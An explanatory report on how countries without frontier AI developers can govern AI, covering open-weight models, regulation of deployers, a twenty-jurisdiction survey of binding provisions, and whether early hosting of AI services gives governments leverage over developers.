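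Local computing power provides some insurance, because a country can use it to run *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot later withdraw. However, these models are less capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries combine open-weight models with negotiated guarantees of access, such as compute-for-access deals would provide. This would make a host less dependent on a developer but give it no say in how the developer builds its models.

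### Governing the companies that use AI

Countries without a frontier developer can still regulate the businesses that use AI on their territory. *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer) calls these countries *deployer states*. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot has offices, staff and money in the country, so a regulator there can fine it without help from abroad. Like the FCA's power over banks and Utah's chatbot law, this authority does not depend on hosting early deployments.

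They also expect deployers to be easier to regulate than developers because there are so many of them. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, so small firms can compete. No firm then has the power to resist the rules alone, and companies that follow them have a reason to report competitors that do not. A regulator can also hire people who understand these products without outbidding a few very rich companies. The argument depends on competition, so it weakens if a handful of cloud providers come to supply most of the finished products as well.

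The main reply is that some risks lie in the model itself. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce them, and if it can, people can misuse it wherever it is available. A regulator can punish a local company that offers the model or a person who misuses it, but cannot retrain the model.

Hacker and colleagues consider it much harder to enforce rules against a few large foreign developers than against local businesses, and think only a handful of governments can do it alone. They advise other governments to form coalitions in the international bodies that write technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote. A small country could gain more influence there than through its own laws, although a standard matters to a developer mainly if a large market adopts it.

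### What twenty jurisdictions have made binding

Schwab and colleagues examined what governments without a frontier developer have adopted. Their sample covers nineteen countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, the UAE, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, plus the EU. France and Canada qualify because their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, train models below the survey's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

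Five researchers searched for official documents adopted or published by 30 July 2026, from statutes to draft bills and guidance. They looked for provisions on four subjects:

- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models or checking claims about them;
- prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and detecting violations;
- reporting serious incidents.

An AI model helped extract much of the text, and the researchers checked every record against the original. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. When a search found nothing, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence.

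They found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, of which 85 were binding:

**85 ÷ 382 ≈ 22 per cent**

Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the total.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Model developers and others |
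| Brazil | 18 | Mainly courts, election campaigns and people subject to criminal law |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online services and people subject to criminal law, but not model developers as such |
| South Korea | 8 | AI businesses, including model developers |
| UAE | 2 | Companies under the data protection rules of a Dubai financial free zone |

Only six of the survey's 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, required developers to evaluate their own models. The survey's abstract mentions only the EU requirement, but its detailed count includes the Korean one. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required developers to report serious incidents.

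Eleven jurisdictions had created a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. Britain's institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. Its tests may well improve a model, but the institute cannot order the developer to change the model or delay its release.

The survey probably understates some governments' influence, because it records what rules require rather than what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The UAE's central bank can put similar pressure on banks, which risk their licences if they ignore its guidance. The survey also leaves out military and national security rules. It may overstate the EU's influence, because the researchers based their categories partly on EU law.

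The researchers did not set out to test whether hosting gives governments leverage, but their results offer little evidence that it does. The UAE is building one of the world's largest AI campuses, and the United Kingdom opened the first financial sandbox, yet neither legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU does, and it has a very large market. South Korea is the exception, since it has such a requirement with only about 52 million people. Its requirement covers only models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet two further conditions, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. South Korea has shown that a medium-sized country can write such a rule, but not yet that a foreign developer will accept an expensive one.

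### Separating early hosting from size

The best evidence for an effect of early hosting would be a case where a small host outside the developer's home country got the developer to make a costly change to its systems everywhere. The influence would also have to last. None of the cases so far meets this description. Utah, for example, tightened its terms for Doctronic, but only within a local trial.

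California hosted self-driving cars early, but it is also a huge market and Waymo's home state. Any of these could have contributed to Waymo's national pause, so the case doesn't show whether early hosting gave California leverage. Malta's experience suggests that influence comes from market size, because the market open to its licensees grew while its early start stayed the same.

The hosting theory would also gain support if a large market that hosted late could not get terms that a small early host had obtained. The EU's trouble with Meta is not such a case, because no early host is known to have won such terms from Meta. The June withdrawal isn't one either, because early hosts lost access along with everyone else.

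A fairer test would compare places of similar size. Arizona and Massachusetts each have a little over seven million people, but only Arizona has hosted Waymo for a decade. Suppose both states demanded the same expensive outside review of the company's software. If Waymo accepted it in Arizona and stayed out of Massachusetts, its depots, factory and regular riders in Arizona would be a likely reason, although Boston's winters might be another. If Waymo also made the resulting changes in its other cities, that would suggest Arizona had gained influence beyond its own roads.
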